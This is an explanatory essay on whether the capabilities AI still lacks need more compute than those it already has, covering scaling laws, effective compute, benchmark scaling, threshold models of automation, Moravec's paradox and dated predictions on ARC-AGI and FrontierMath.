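# Whether the capabilities AI still lacks are harder per unit of compute than those it has

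## What does it mean for one capability to be harder per unit of compute than another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved since about 2010 largely because developers have used more and more computation, which the field calls compute. As compute grew, AI systems came to pass many written tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They have lagged at working for a long time without supervision, succeeding at a task every time, handling objects with a robot's hands, and doing research without being given a question.

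People disagree about what it means that AI still lacks some capabilities. On the low-hanging-fruit view, AI first solved the tasks that needed the least compute, so each further gain will take more compute. On the steady-gains view, AI is improving at the remaining capabilities at about the same rate as it did at the earlier ones, and will continue to. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "harder per unit of compute" has several meanings, and a capability can be hard in one sense and easy in another.

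### Compute, and the two times developers spend it

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one) using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training one takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. Making the prediction takes two of the six, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes the other four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took roughly 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times more at each step.

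Training compute is the calculation a developer uses once to build a model. Inference compute is the calculation the model uses each time it works on a task. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and guessed that a model's lifetime inference compute will roughly equal its training compute.

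Training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of data, mostly text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards successful attempts, which makes similar ones more likely. This requires a way to recognise success, so reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. Since late 2024 developers have used it to make "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Models could use extra inference compute before then, but reinforcement learning made them use it far more efficiently.

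### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. For language models the error is usually the loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, writes the basic law in this form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

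Here C is compute, A is a constant, the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls, and L∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the law without the floor and found an exponent for compute of about 0.05. At that exponent, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, a little over a million, because (2²⁰)^(−0.05) equals one half. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, gives the same result from the original graph, where the loss drops from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. A second halving would take another factor of a million.

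The million is only a rough figure, though. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor, the level of loss that no model could beat, can make an exponent look less than half its true size. If the true exponent for the loss above the floor were 0.10, halving that part of the loss would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the compute. Ord also points to the later Chinchilla law, named after a DeepMind model, under which returns to compute look even worse than under a power law. But a floor bends the curve in the same way, so some of the apparent worsening may only be the loss approaching the floor. These laws are in any case fitted to limited ranges of compute, and the slope can differ between ranges.

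The gap between loss and ability is larger. Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and Ord grants that they could plainly see a leap at each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. So a small exponent can't settle the argument between the two views. It held throughout the years when AI learned to write code and pass exams, and it isn't broken down by task.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms also let a developer get the same result with less compute. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain, or the amount an older method would have needed to do as well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from more than 200 language-model evaluations between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. Ord multiplies a threefold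 gain by a fourfold yearly rise in physical compute and gets effective compute growing about twelvefold a year.

The algorithmic part of that figure is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no gain to fiftyfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If so, slower growth in physical compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

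Measured algorithmic progress in image recognition depends heavily on the accuracy standard one picks, which makes it harder to compare capabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed to label 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, more than ten times as fast. Effective compute can therefore grow at very different speeds for an easy standard and a demanding one over the same period, and an average from language prediction may be a poor guide to either.

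### Three senses of "harder"

"Harder" can mean that a capability has a higher compute threshold, which is the level of effective compute at which a system first does the task to a stated standard. The thresholds of many tasks together determine the task spacing, which is how many more tasks become solvable with each tenfold rise in effective compute. On the low-hanging-fruit view, this number falls as compute rises, while on the steady-gains view it stays about the same.

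The compute threshold for a capability is very hard to predict, though it is easy to find once the capability has appeared. Epoch AI points out that while models score no better than random guessing on a test, it is hard to predict how much more compute they will need to beat chance. The threshold for a capability that has not appeared is therefore unknown and may not be high.

"Harder" can also refer to how much compute it takes to improve further on a task that systems can already partly do. These gains are easier to predict, since scores usually keep rising with compute once they have started to. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute had recently brought gains of about 14% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and about 19% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. A task might have a low threshold and still be hard in this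 sense, if a model trained with modest compute sometimes gets it right but getting it right nearly always takes vastly more compute.

The remaining sense is the cost of the inference compute a system uses per completed task, compared with what a person would charge. The compute includes failed attempts. If a model succeeds once in four attempts, each success takes the compute of four attempts, plus the work of finding out which one succeeded.

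The ARC-AGI puzzles show how much these measures can differ. Each puzzle gives a few before-and-after examples on coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. At the end of 2024, OpenAI showed an early version of its reasoning model o3 solving them. Judged by the compute threshold, such puzzles were now within AI's reach.

Further gains looked harder per unit of compute. In its highest-compute setting, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt. Any further puzzles it solved through the extra attempts took roughly a thousand times the inference compute of a single try. After comparing results with the compute used, Ord said he was less impressed by o3's improvement over o1, the previous model, and more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model that beat the trend with a thousandth of the compute.

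Ord puts the AI's cost at about $30,000 per puzzle. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he guessed that someone hired online would solve one for under $5, which makes the AI at least 6,000 times as expensive. His ten-year-old solves one in about four minutes. Epoch AI cites a research-engineering test in which AI agents beat human experts on tasks of up to a couple of hours, at about a tenth of the human wage. Measured by cost per completed task, a puzzle that a child can solve was therefore far harder for AI than research-engineering tasks that take experts a couple of hours.

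Such comparisons need a date. Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year or faster. At that rate, a puzzle that costs $30,000 to solve would cost less than $5 in under four years, and the ranking of the two tasks could change well before then.

### Why ten points on one test are not ten points on another

Measuring how much compute further gains take requires a unit of gain. Percentage points on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, are the obvious unit, but a point on one benchmark does not represent the same gain as a point on another.

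Ho, Denain and colleagues make this precise. They fitted one model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, in which the score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is now the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, reflects how widely the benchmark's questions spread in difficulty and is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law. The function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

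The same paper estimates how much capability rises with training compute when the algorithms stay the same, which lets us calculate the compute needed for a ten-point gain. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 60% takes about 11 times the compute, while on a benchmark with a slope of 4 it takes about 1.8 times. Going from 85% to 95% on the first benchmark takes more than 1,300 times the compute, because the curve flattens near the top. These multipliers are rough, since the underlying estimate varied a good deal between the three model families used to produce it. Even so, they show that slower score gains on a new test than on an old one do not by themselves establish that the new capability is harder per unit of compute.

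A test's mix of questions can also hide progress. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of individual questions on 25 popular benchmarks. On 10 of them, difficulty was clearly not spread evenly from easy to hard. Some benchmarks also had wide gaps, with no questions over a stretch of difficulty. A model can improve a great deal inside such a gap while its score hardly moves, so a plateau on a chart may reflect missing questions. The paper also proves that when an improvement is no wider than the largest gap, running the test more times cannot guarantee that anyone will detect it.

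Putting many benchmarks on one scale helps. Epoch AI uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assumes that ability is one quantity, but their paper found exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on one that involves locating places from images. An index that treats capability as one number cannot by itself show that some capabilities respond less to compute than others. Evidence for that would come from results that differ from what the index predicts.

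Another option is to measure in a unit that has meaning outside the test. The time horizon, which the AI-testing organisation METR introduced in 2025, is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take minutes or all night. METR estimates horizons from a set of mostly software tasks with known human completion times, so they may not carry over to other work, such as running an office.

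### What would count as having the missing capabilities

A threshold needs a stated standard, and for the four lagging abilities people rarely state one. The following are demanding but checkable in principle.

An AI system can do long tasks if it finishes projects that take a skilled person several weeks, and does so without help at least 80% of the time. It is reliable if it succeeds at nearly every attempt, say 99 in 100, at tasks it can do, including when someone rewords them slightly. It can manipulate physical objects if a robot it controls handles unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms about as dependably and quickly as a person. It can do open-ended research if it picks a worthwhile question, investigates it and judges the result well enough that specialists would accept the work from a colleague.

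The last of these, open-ended tasks, is the hardest to chart because the tasks have no fixed answer to mark against and choosing the goal is part of the work. Software is the easiest area to check automatically, and Epoch AI's 2025 review listed benchmarks for fixing small bugs, doing freelance coding jobs and reproducing a paper's results. But it found that arguably no benchmark thoroughly covered large projects that start from loose requirements, such as building a new kind of database. Without a benchmark, there is no score to plot against compute, so claims about the slope rest on judgment.

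## Why might the remaining capabilities be harder?

The simplest argument for the low-hanging-fruit view is that effective compute has risen for years, and AI can first do a task when effective compute reaches that task's threshold. The tasks AI still cannot do must therefore have higher thresholds than the ones it can. This argument needs no benchmark scores. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the process to a flood. Human abilities form a landscape whose height is their difficulty for computers, and the water rises as computers improve, covering the lowest land first.

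The argument that the remaining tasks have higher thresholds is nearly true by definition, so we can't use it to predict whether progress will slow. It was just as true in 2016, when AI could not yet write useful programs or hold a conversation about a text. Those tasks had higher thresholds than anything AI could do then, and AI learned them within a few years.

AI may lack a capability for reasons other than the compute it requires. Economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assigns each kind of work a compute requirement, which is infinite until someone discovers how a machine could do the work. When compute is scarce, machines take over a worker's tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. When compute is plentiful but methods are scarce, they take over tasks in the order that people discover the methods, so a remaining task might need very little compute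 once someone finds the method. Missing training data or clumsy robot hands could also hold back a task that needs little compute. AI's lack of an ability is therefore weak evidence that the ability requires a lot of compute.

### From thresholds to a rate of progress

Whether progress slows depends on how the thresholds are spread out. Suppose we place every task on a scale that counts powers of ten, so that a task needing 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute sits at 24 and a task needing ten times as much sits at 25. Then:

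tasks newly solved per year = task spacing × powers of ten of effective compute added per year

Suppose, using invented numbers, that effective compute grows tenfold each year. AI solves ten new tasks a year if each tenfold increase passes the thresholds for ten tasks, but only four if it passes the thresholds for four.

Now suppose there are ten tasks between 24 and 25, ten between 25 and 26, and so on. Each new task needs more compute than any task before it, yet AI keeps solving ten a year. So tasks can keep getting harder indefinitely without slowing AI's progress.

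Both sides agree that, in the literal sense, the remaining tasks are harder per unit of compute. In the even case, each tenfold increase in compute yields ten tasks, but going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP takes an extra 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the next step takes an extra 9 × 10²⁵. The number of tasks gained per FLOP therefore falls tenfold each year, even if the steady-gains view is right. Progress stays steady only because developers multiply effective compute every year instead of adding a fixed amount. The two sides disagree about whether the number of tasks gained per tenfold increase is also falling, for instance from ten to seven to four.

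That number depends on how one counts tasks. Someone who splits office work into fifty tasks and plumbing into five will find that AI progresses quickly while learning office work and slowly afterwards. Someone who splits them the other way will find the opposite. A count needs weights, such as the wages employers pay for each task, and different weights can give different answers about whether tasks are becoming sparser.

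### What modellers have assumed about the spacing

Several researchers have built the threshold model into forecasts, and each had to choose a spacing. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than AI that could do a fifth of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

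If the remaining 80% of tasks take four powers of ten of effective compute, each tenfold rise covers 20 percentage points. At the plausible extremes of one and eight powers of ten, it would cover 80 or 10 points, respectively. Davidson estimated that without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half a power of ten a year, so crossing the gap would take eight years. His fuller simulation, which used his best guesses and let AI speed up research along the way, gave about five years.

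*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* interpolates between the compute needed for 20% of tasks and the compute needed for all of them. It does not estimate how tasks are spread between those two points, so its forecast can't show whether the last tasks are further apart in compute than the first.

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, the share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches a first threshold. By default, each tenfold increase in effective compute after that adds the same number of percentage points until AI can do every task. If AI could already do 10% of tasks and the rest were spread evenly across five tenfold increases in effective compute (both numbers are invented), each increase would add 18 percentage points. *GATE* uses this straight line on a logarithmic scale for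 simplicity, and a user could replace it with any other curve.

In GATE, harder tasks still take more compute, but the increase comes at inference. The minimum inference compute for a task rises exponentially with the task's place in the order of difficulty. If a task requires somewhat more training compute than the largest training run has used, AI can still do it by using extra inference compute, up to a limit. The number of tasks AI can do can therefore grow steadily, even though each new task takes more compute to perform than the one before.

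In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank small units of human work by the compute a machine needs to do them, with uneven gaps between the units. Machines can do everything below a frontier that rises exponentially. What happens as the frontier rises depends on how much work lies at each level of compute.

In their "business-as-usual" scenario, the distribution is a Pareto distribution, which has an endless tail. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining work each period, which puts the low-hanging-fruit view into mathematical form. In an invented example, if 100 tasks remained and each tenfold rise in compute removed a fifth of what was left, the successive gains would be 20 tasks, 16 and about 13. After ten such rises, about 11 tasks would still be left.

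In two other scenarios, the ranking has an upper limit, so machines eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh take this seriously because the human brain has finite computing power, so no task that people do can need unlimited compute. In their remaining scenario, a burst of automation, perhaps of office work, is followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Of the four, this scenario best matches the low-hanging-fruit view.

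Korinek and Suh chose these shapes for illustration. They set full automation at 20 years in one bounded scenario and 5 years in the other because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave that range in 2023. None of these studies measured the spacing, so a case for the low-hanging-fruit view needs an independent reason to think that the remaining tasks take an unusual amount of compute.

### Moravec's paradox

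The best-known reason comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that the brain is extremely good at seeing and moving because animals have been doing both for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are still bad at it.

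In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec also estimated the brain's computing power at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion and then scaling up to the whole brain. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, worked out moves at the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of that. He expected machines to match people at more common skills as general-purpose computers overtook Deep Blue. By his estimates, chess needed less computing power than everyday abilities, but a thirtyfold gap is small compared with recent compute growth.

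Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, developed the argument further in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He starts by estimating that the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, do the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. That is about the power of a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Over the billion seconds it takes a person to reach about age 30, this adds up to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

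GPT-4's training run already used more compute than a human brain is estimated to use in a lifetime, and leading AI systems learn from far more data than a person ever sees. Erdil argues that if the brain learned no more efficiently than these systems, AI would already be superhuman. Since people are still better at many things, he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for them.

If each synapse is like one of a neural network's parameters, the brain holds about 100 terabytes of information. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times smaller. The genome therefore has room only for the brain's general design, its rules for learning and some basic instincts, so each person has to learn their other skills. On this account, evolution did the equivalent of designing a neural network and its training method, rather than training the network.

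Evolution had more opportunity to improve the learning rules for some skills than for others. Erdil says a skill will be hard for AI to match if it meets two conditions. It must be old, because natural selection is slow, and doing it better must have helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. Seeing, hearing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage if the others of its species are bad at it. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees matters a great deal but is too recent to meet the first condition.

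This would also explain why the paradox seems surprising. Strong selection for a skill leaves people nearly equal at it, and people tend to think a task is easy when nobody is much better at it than anyone else. Nobody has a metabolism ten times more efficient than other people's, but Erdil thinks one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. He suggests using the gap between typical and top performers with similar training as a rough sign of when AI will take over a task, with a larger gap suggesting an earlier date.

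From this he predicted that AI would soon automate some or all of the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and digital art, and parts of senior management. He expected surgeons, plumbers and car mechanics to keep their jobs for longer, because their work demands perception and dexterity. He called the picture speculative and acknowledged as a weak point that if evolution had quickly found the best possible design for an old skill, the further millions of years would have added nothing.

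An evolutionarily old skill has a high compute threshold because a developer with a worse algorithm than evolution's needs more compute or data to make up for it. Erdil's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that robot manipulation will take a lot of compute, but that the abstract reasoning in research will take relatively little, so it doesn't imply that all the remaining capabilities are hard. It also only ranks tasks by difficulty. To conclude that each increase in compute will bring fewer new capabilities, one would have to show that a large share of the remaining tasks depend on old skills and that their thresholds are far apart.

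### The same premises, faster and slower

Ten weeks later, in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) used the brain to argue that people underestimate AI. He accepts that extrapolating from past results works for tasks AI can already partly do, but thinks the brain is a better guide for tasks it can't do at all. He infers from the brain that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run, 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a lifetime's data are enough for any cognitive task a person can do, given a good enough learning algorithm. In his view, AI developers have the compute and, for most tasks, the data, but lack the algorithm.

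He then estimated the chance of finding it. He took 10⁴⁵ FLOP as the most computation evolution could have used and about 10³⁰ as the most developers had used so far, and assumed that the amount needed to discover a brain-quality set of algorithms was equally likely to lie at any power of ten between them. If developers' total grew a thousandfold by 2030, they would cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, a 20% chance. He halved this to 10% because his model might be wrong, but added that the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

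A discovery like that would lower many thresholds at once. Tasks that look far apart with today's methods could then be solved at about the same time, so a capability with a high threshold now won't necessarily arrive late.

In April 2025, Erdil used Moravec's paradox to argue for longer timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. His median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and he put the chance of this happening within 10 years at about 30%. He noted that many of his colleagues at Epoch AI expected it sooner.

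Erdil also expects AI's advantage over people in speed and cost to keep shrinking as it takes on tasks closer to what the brain does well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He concluded that doing all remote work with AI would at first take at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people now doing it use.

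He then estimated when that much compute might exist. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year in 20 years would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equivalent to four million human brains by the same estimate.

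The other part of the case is about revenue. Erdil estimated that the world's remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in about eight years if it kept growing at a constant rate, but he expected growth to slow, as the internet industry's did after 2000. The 20-year figure therefore rests partly on this expected slowdown, which doesn't depend on Moravec's paradox.

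The series of speed advantages is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it has only three points and they measure quite different things. Computers have multiplied large numbers since the 1950s, while Deep Research was a few months old when Erdil wrote, so computers have had much longer to improve at the older tasks. A fair test would compare the AI's advantage at each task when it could first do that task, but Erdil gives only one set of figures.

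### The case against the paradox

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in a newsletter about AI as an ordinary technology, rejects the paradox. Its first objection is that nobody has tested it. A test would measure how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI, and look for a negative relationship between the two. Researchers instead tend to study tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing football, or hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web.

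Many tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices and reading undeciphered ancient scripts. If people look only at tasks where human and machine difficulty differ, it will seem that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. This selection reflects which tasks researchers find interesting, and a similar problem affects benchmarks.

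The second objection is to the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs of the 1970s that could, for example, plan how to stack blocks, but that worked only in small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense, which the paradox counts as hard for AI. The critic suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system can learn without the older abilities it depends on.

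The critic offers other explanations for why some tasks are hard for AI. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once whether it won, but no program can get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. In medicine, AI may be limited by how much anyone knows. Neither limit depends on biology or on how much compute a developer has.

Much of the first objection doesn't apply to Erdil's version. He thinks brains and neural networks work on similar principles, and that difficulty for one would track difficulty for the other if natural selection had not optimized some skills so much more than others. His view therefore allows for tasks that are easy or hard for both. But the demand for a test still applies. A researcher could rank a broad sample of tasks by the gap between typical and top performers and compare the ranking with the dates when AI matched people. Erdil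 instead relies on examples such as chess and language, where he already knew the outcome.

Computer vision is evidence for both sides. Vision is an evolutionarily old skill, and AI matched people at recognising objects long after it beat them at chess, which is consistent with the paradox. The critic attributes the delay to hardware. The main ideas behind the successful method existed in the 1980s, but the 2012 breakthrough needed graphics chips, which researchers had only recently begun to use for AI. This fits well with a high compute threshold. But anyone who cited the paradox in 2010 to argue that vision would remain out of reach was proved wrong within about three years.

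A more recent result from robotics fits Erdil's argument less well. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that a humanoid robot had run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person ever has. The best robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that picking up a Coke was still very difficult. Running is an old and heavily selected skill, yet robots mastered it before they could handle everyday objects. A flat track is much simpler than a kitchen or a forest, so this doesn't refute Erdil, but "old and heavily selected" is clearly too coarse to rank physical skills against one another.

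The critic doesn't challenge the genome argument or the claim that follows from it, that the brain's resources are enough for any cognitive task people do. That claim supports an upper limit on compute thresholds, at least for a developer with good enough algorithms, and so counts against an endless tail of ever harder tasks. The objections weaken Erdil's ranking of skills but don't refute it. Dexterous physical work has come late, but robots also have far less data to learn from than language models do, so we can't tell from the order of events whether difficulty or lack of data caused the delay.

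Erdil and the critic disagree most clearly about legal reasoning and scientific research. Both are recent skills, with large differences between typical and excellent performers, so Erdil's reasoning implies that AI will master them early. The critic expects them to come late because nobody can check the results quickly. Erdil's account would gain support if AI became good at open-ended research while robots still struggled with kitchen work, and the critic's would if AI progress in research stayed mostly within problems a computer can mark.

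### When physical work costs far more compute

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides the tasks in Restrepo's economic model into cognitive and physical ones and assumes that the physical ones take much more compute to automate. Restrepo's model already lets the amount of compute differ between kinds of work, although Bara says it assumes the same amount for all tasks. Bara adds the grouping and the possibility that some physical work would take an infinite amount of compute. Restrepo assumes that the amount eventually becomes finite for all work.

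In Bara's numerical example, matching an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ FLOP if the work is cognitive and 10²¹ if it is physical. The world starts with 10²² FLOP a year, growing by about 22% a year, and people work a billion hours. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Workers' share of income falls to about half after the first date and to zero after the second.

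The 80-year gap depends as much on the growth rate as on the paradox. The two compute requirements are seven powers of ten apart, and compute growing at 22% a year takes 11.5 years to increase tenfold. If it grew tenfold a year, the gap would be seven years. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, though the world's total stock of compute need not grow as fast.

Bara's compute estimates are weakly supported. Bara cites Erdil's essay on the paradox for the compute that robots need, but the essay contains no such figures. Erdil estimates that a whole brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in an hour. Bara's figure for physical work is roughly 30 to 3,000 times more than a person uses for the same work, which suggests it is too high, though AI with poor algorithms might well need that much at first. An infinite compute requirement is harder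 to defend, because human brains already control bodies that do all of this work. If machines can never do some of it, the cause is more likely to be hands, energy or methods than a shortage of compute.

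## How have earlier claims about what would be hard for AI fared?

People have often misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess. Supporters of the steady-gains view argue that people keep naming a capability AI lacks and explaining why it will be hard, and that AI then gains it within a few years. If so, the current list of missing capabilities may be no better a guide to what will be hard than earlier lists were.

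Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, so predictions that people wrote down and dated are a fairer test. Several from 2025 and 2026 concern the same few benchmarks.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it has memorised. For years, scaling seemed to help little. Chollet and his co-authors report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score stayed around 34%. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the new reasoning models, solved most of the puzzles.

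A harder second set, ARC-AGI-2, remained hard for AI for about a year. When it came out in 2025, o3 scored about 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's public competition reached 24%. By the end of the year, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 a puzzle. In March 2026 the technology news site The Decoder described both sets as effectively saturated, largely thanks to better software around the models.

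ARC-AGI-3 came out that month. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. People can finish every game, but every leading model scored below 1%.

The scoring rule explains part of that gap. It squares a player's efficiency, so a system that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for a level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A very low score can therefore result from slow play as well as failure. A LessWrong user, momom2, objected that the rule punishes below-human play for no good reason and that the baseline was noisy. ARC Prize changed the baseline in April after finding that one unlucky early choice could ruin a player's score (*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*). Under the revised scoring, the best model from the time of launch still got about 0.5%.

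Chollet had guessed in February 2026 that the test would last about a year. ARC Prize measured 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both figures:

| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Score at the "high" reasoning setting |
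|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% | 54.8% |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The Standard score is the one to compare with earlier models, because its harness treats every developer's model alike. At the same reasoning setting, changing the harness alone added 45 points. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI saw in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So some of the model's apparent lack of ability was due to missing memory in the test software.

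Even on the stricter figure, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in just over five months. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, the whole test cost about $48,000 at the medium reasoning setting and $26,000 at the maximum, because the model wasted fewer moves when it reasoned longer.

### Mathematics

In February 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, Christiano at about 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, all but the hardest, which was enough for gold. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. A year earlier, DeepMind's specialised systems had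 reached the silver standard but took up to three days on some problems, whereas the 2025 models worked within the contest's time limit.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check, took longer. In July 2025, Epoch AI added the hardest level, Tier 4, with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra then solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

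The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. A model that answers a faulty problem correctly can be marked wrong, so the early scores probably understate what those models could do, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

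### A forecast that expected reasoning to come first

In early 2025, Epoch AI published an essay with forecasts based on the low-hanging-fruit view. It predicted that AI would "solve" the tasks at which it already showed some competence, such as programming and mathematics, and improve more slowly at those where it had so far been unimpressive. These were mainly tasks requiring agency, meaning the pursuit of a goal through many steps, and coherence over long stretches of work. Animals evolved both abilities early, so by Moravec's paradox these abilities should be hard for AI to match.

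Forecasts for tasks expected to be easy for AI were too optimistic. Epoch AI's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and about 75% on FrontierMath. Anthropic reported about 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and OpenAI reported about 40% on FrontierMath's first three tiers for GPT-5.2 in December.

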